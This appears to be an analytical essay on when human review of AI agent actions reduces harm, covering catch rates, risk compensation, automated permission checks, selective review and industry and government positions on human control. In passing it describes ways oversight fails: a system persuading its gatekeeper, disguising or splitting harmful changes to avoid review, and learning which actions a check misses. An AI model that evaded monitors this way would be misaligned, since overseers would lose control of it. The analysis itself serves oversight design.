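An agent might make frequent mistakes that are easy to undo, such as overwriting files that have backups. If it takes 200 actions a day, 1 percent of them are mistakes, and each mistake costs $20 to repair, the expected harm is $40 a day. An employee who spends 15 seconds reviewing each action needs 50 minutes a day, which costs $50 at $60 an hour. At a 13.6 percent catch rate, the review saves $5.44. Even a perfect reviewer would cost the company $10 a day more than they saved, so it makes more sense to invest in better backups than in better reviewers.

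The answer changes for a system that repeatedly attempts something serious, such as stealing customers' records one database at a time, because a catch can also prevent later attempts. In the earlier example of 50 harmful requests, a reviewer with a 13.6 percent catch rate prevented 87 percent of the harm if the first catch ended the series, but 37 percent if only one catch in ten did. The corresponding limits on m are 7.9 and 1.6. A company in this position gains more from investigating every refusal than from making its reviewers somewhat more alert.

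The kind of extra risk people take also matters. If the check encourages managers to let the system make 75 requests rather than 50, and the first catch ends the series, the expected number of successes stays at about six, because somebody will almost certainly have stopped the system before it reaches the extra requests. If managers instead give the system access to larger databases, the expected damage rises because each success does more harm.

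When one action could do enormous and irreversible harm, the cost of reviewers' time hardly matters, but a small amount of false assurance can make a valuable review harmful. Suppose a proposed action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, an expected loss of $100,000. A review with a 13.6 percent catch rate is worth $13,600 if m is 1, and about $5,000 if m is 1.1. If m is 1.2, the review adds about $3,700 to the expected loss.

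An irreversible loss of control over an AI system is the extreme version of this case. A system able to cause it may also be able to persuade its gatekeeper, which would put c near zero. Evidence arrives too late to help, so unless a hold gives other people time to step in, the check does harm if it leads people to take any extra risk. It would be reasonable to keep the check anyway, in case the system is less persuasive than feared, but not to give the system more power because of it.

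### The alternatives to a human check

So far the comparison has been with having no check, but a company usually has other options. Suppose an agent would bring in $50,000 a year and cause $200,000 of expected harm if nothing stopped its harmful commands. The next table applies the Claude Code results to this example. It treats all harmful commands as equally costly, sets m at 1 and leaves out reviewers' time.

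| Arrangement | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| No check | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| A person approves every command | $173,000 | −$123,000 |
| Automated check | $22,000 | +$28,000 |
| Both, and either can block a command | $21,000 | +$29,000 |
| Not using the agent | $0 | $0 |

The human check saves $27,000 compared with no check, but a company that could have only the human check should not use the agent. With the automated check already in place, adding a person saves about $1,100 a year, enough to pay for 19 hours of review at $60 an hour, or less than five minutes per working day.

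The break-even point also depends on the arrangement being replaced. A new arrangement reduces harm only if m stays below the share of harmful actions that get through under the old one, divided by the share that get through under the new one. The automated check alone missed 116 dangerous commands, and the check and a person together missed 110, so adding the person reduces harm only if m stays below about 1.05. Managers who took 6 percent more risk because "an employee also approves everything" would cancel the benefit.

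An automated check can encourage risk-taking too. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Replacing the testers with the automated check reduces harm only if m, the factor by which attempted harm grows, stays below 910/116, or about 7.8. Working nine times longer without a pause doesn't mean attempting nine times as much harm, and the 25 percent rise in code changes suggests a much smaller m. But a company that responded by giving its agents far more dangerous work could lose the whole gain.

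The 89 percent catch rate may not hold elsewhere either. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that an earlier version of the automated check missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. But developers can fix software faster than they can retrain every user. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples for two weeks, and Anthropic's changes then lowered its miss rate from 12 to 7 percent on a set of attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen.

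Going without a check adds little risk when the agent itself almost never attempts the harmful action. Anthropic commissioned a test of hidden malicious instructions, which attackers plant in web pages and files for an agent to read. Even with permission checks off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against its latest models. That result covers only one kind of attack, though, and does not show how the same models behave when their own plans go wrong.

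### Reviewing a few decisions instead of all of them

People can review a small number of decisions more carefully than a large number. Let q be the share of expected harm that lies in the few actions a company selects for review. If reviewers catch a share c₁ of harm when they look at everything and c₂ when they look only at the selected actions, the selective review prevents more harm when

q > c₁ / c₂.

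Suppose five of an agent's 200 daily actions delete backups or change a live database, and those five account for 80 percent of the expected harm. In 50 minutes, an employee could review all 200 for 15 seconds each or just those five for ten minutes each. If quick reviews prevent 5 percent of the expected harm from the actions they cover and careful reviews prevent 60 percent, reviewing all 200 prevents 5 percent of the total and reviewing the five prevents 48 percent. Reviewing the five carefully would prevent more harm as long as they accounted for more than about 8 percent of the total.

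The advantage remains when an automated check screens everything first, although the person contributes less. The testers in the Claude Code study caught about 5 percent of the commands that the software missed, which amounts to 0.6 percent of all the harm. If spending ten minutes on each of the five selected actions raised that catch rate to 30 percent for those actions, the person would prevent 2.6 percent of all the harm. The 30 percent is a guess, because no published experiment has measured how much more people catch when they spend ten minutes on each action.

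Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who lets the automated check handle all his coding but looks over Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each step by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health requires approval before Claude sends emails or messages. These are promotional stories about satisfied users, and they don't report how often the reviews catch mistakes. But they show people choosing what to review based on who or what a mistake would affect, which is a better guide than whether a command looks suspicious.

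Selective review fails if the company selects the wrong actions, and a system could disguise a harmful change or split it up to avoid review. Software should therefore select actions by what they can affect, never by how the system describes them, and reviewers should also examine a random sample of the rest.

### What companies, governments and pessimists disagree about

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks c falls too quickly for repeated approval to be a reliable safeguard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares the problem to hospital alarms. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false ones discipline slips, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in the Claude Code study supports his view.

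Brandwine would instead give every agent its own identity, log whom it is working for, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for what it does. Amazon also prohibits some destructive actions and limits each agent's permissions. These measures could lower m, because people who know they will be held responsible for an agent have a reason to give it less power.

Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. The two positions are compatible if senior engineers review relatively few changes and have time to study them.

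Anthropic objects to routine prompts because of both c and the time reviewers spend on them. Its advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes by hand fits the case for selective review, because H is large enough for those changes to justify the time. But the testers who missed 86 percent of dangerous commands were also looking at high-stakes actions, so the advice depends on people paying more attention when they know the stakes beforehand, which Anthropic's study did not test. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer.

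Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models aims to make them attempt harm less often. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), models must accept interruption and shutdown, stay within their authorised task and not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail a task rather than break the code. If training models to follow the code worked, a weak check would become much more valuable, because a system that accepts shutdown cannot try again after being caught. But Microsoft has not yet trained any models on the code, and an overseer cannot assume that a model which misbehaves in other ways will still accept shutdown.

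Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, does not want companies to rely on such obedience. He compares AI models to insiders, such as employees with access to important systems, who can make mistakes or be influenced by others without being malicious. NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists his proposals, including tamper-resistant records, permissions that a model cannot extend, and a person who can stop the model mid-task. These would improve the evidence, shorten the response time and limit the damage from each success, so they would help even when c is zero.

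Nadella also wants a separate model or another independent mechanism to help verify high-impact actions, and warns against AI systems monitoring one another without independent safeguards. That challenges the case for relying on an automated check alone. The check's 89 percent catch rate is a poor guide to how it would perform against a system that has learned which actions it misses, and one such gap could affect every customer at once.

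Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes this as being able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which does not require a person to approve every action. Burnham worries mainly that oversight will weaken as systems improve. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter to him from UK AISI, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

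A principle of permanent control does not set a minimum catch rate, so governments could formally satisfy it with an approval button. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is already becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Burnham's proposal also includes independent experts who check how developers manage risks. These experts could ask for measured catch rates and response times, which would make the principle much harder to satisfy with a button.

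The pessimist's objection is about m, the ratio of the potential harm with the check to the potential harm without it. If developers would build a dangerous system only because they have a human check, the potential harm without the check is zero and m is infinite. The check then can't reduce harm at any catch rate below 100 percent. Developers would have to justify the system by its benefits, and if the possible loss includes everyone's future, a catch rate of 60 percent or even 89 percent is weak justification for building it.

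For today's coding agents, m is probably much closer to 1. Many Claude Code users had already switched prompts off, and when Anthropic removed routine prompts for most customers, there was no sign that those customers used the agent less. Human approval evidently was not the reason most of these people used it. The pessimist's case is stronger for systems that do not exist yet, because a promise of human control may help developers win permission to build them. Developers could make m easier to judge by stating, before they build such a system, whether they would still build it if the human check caught nothing.
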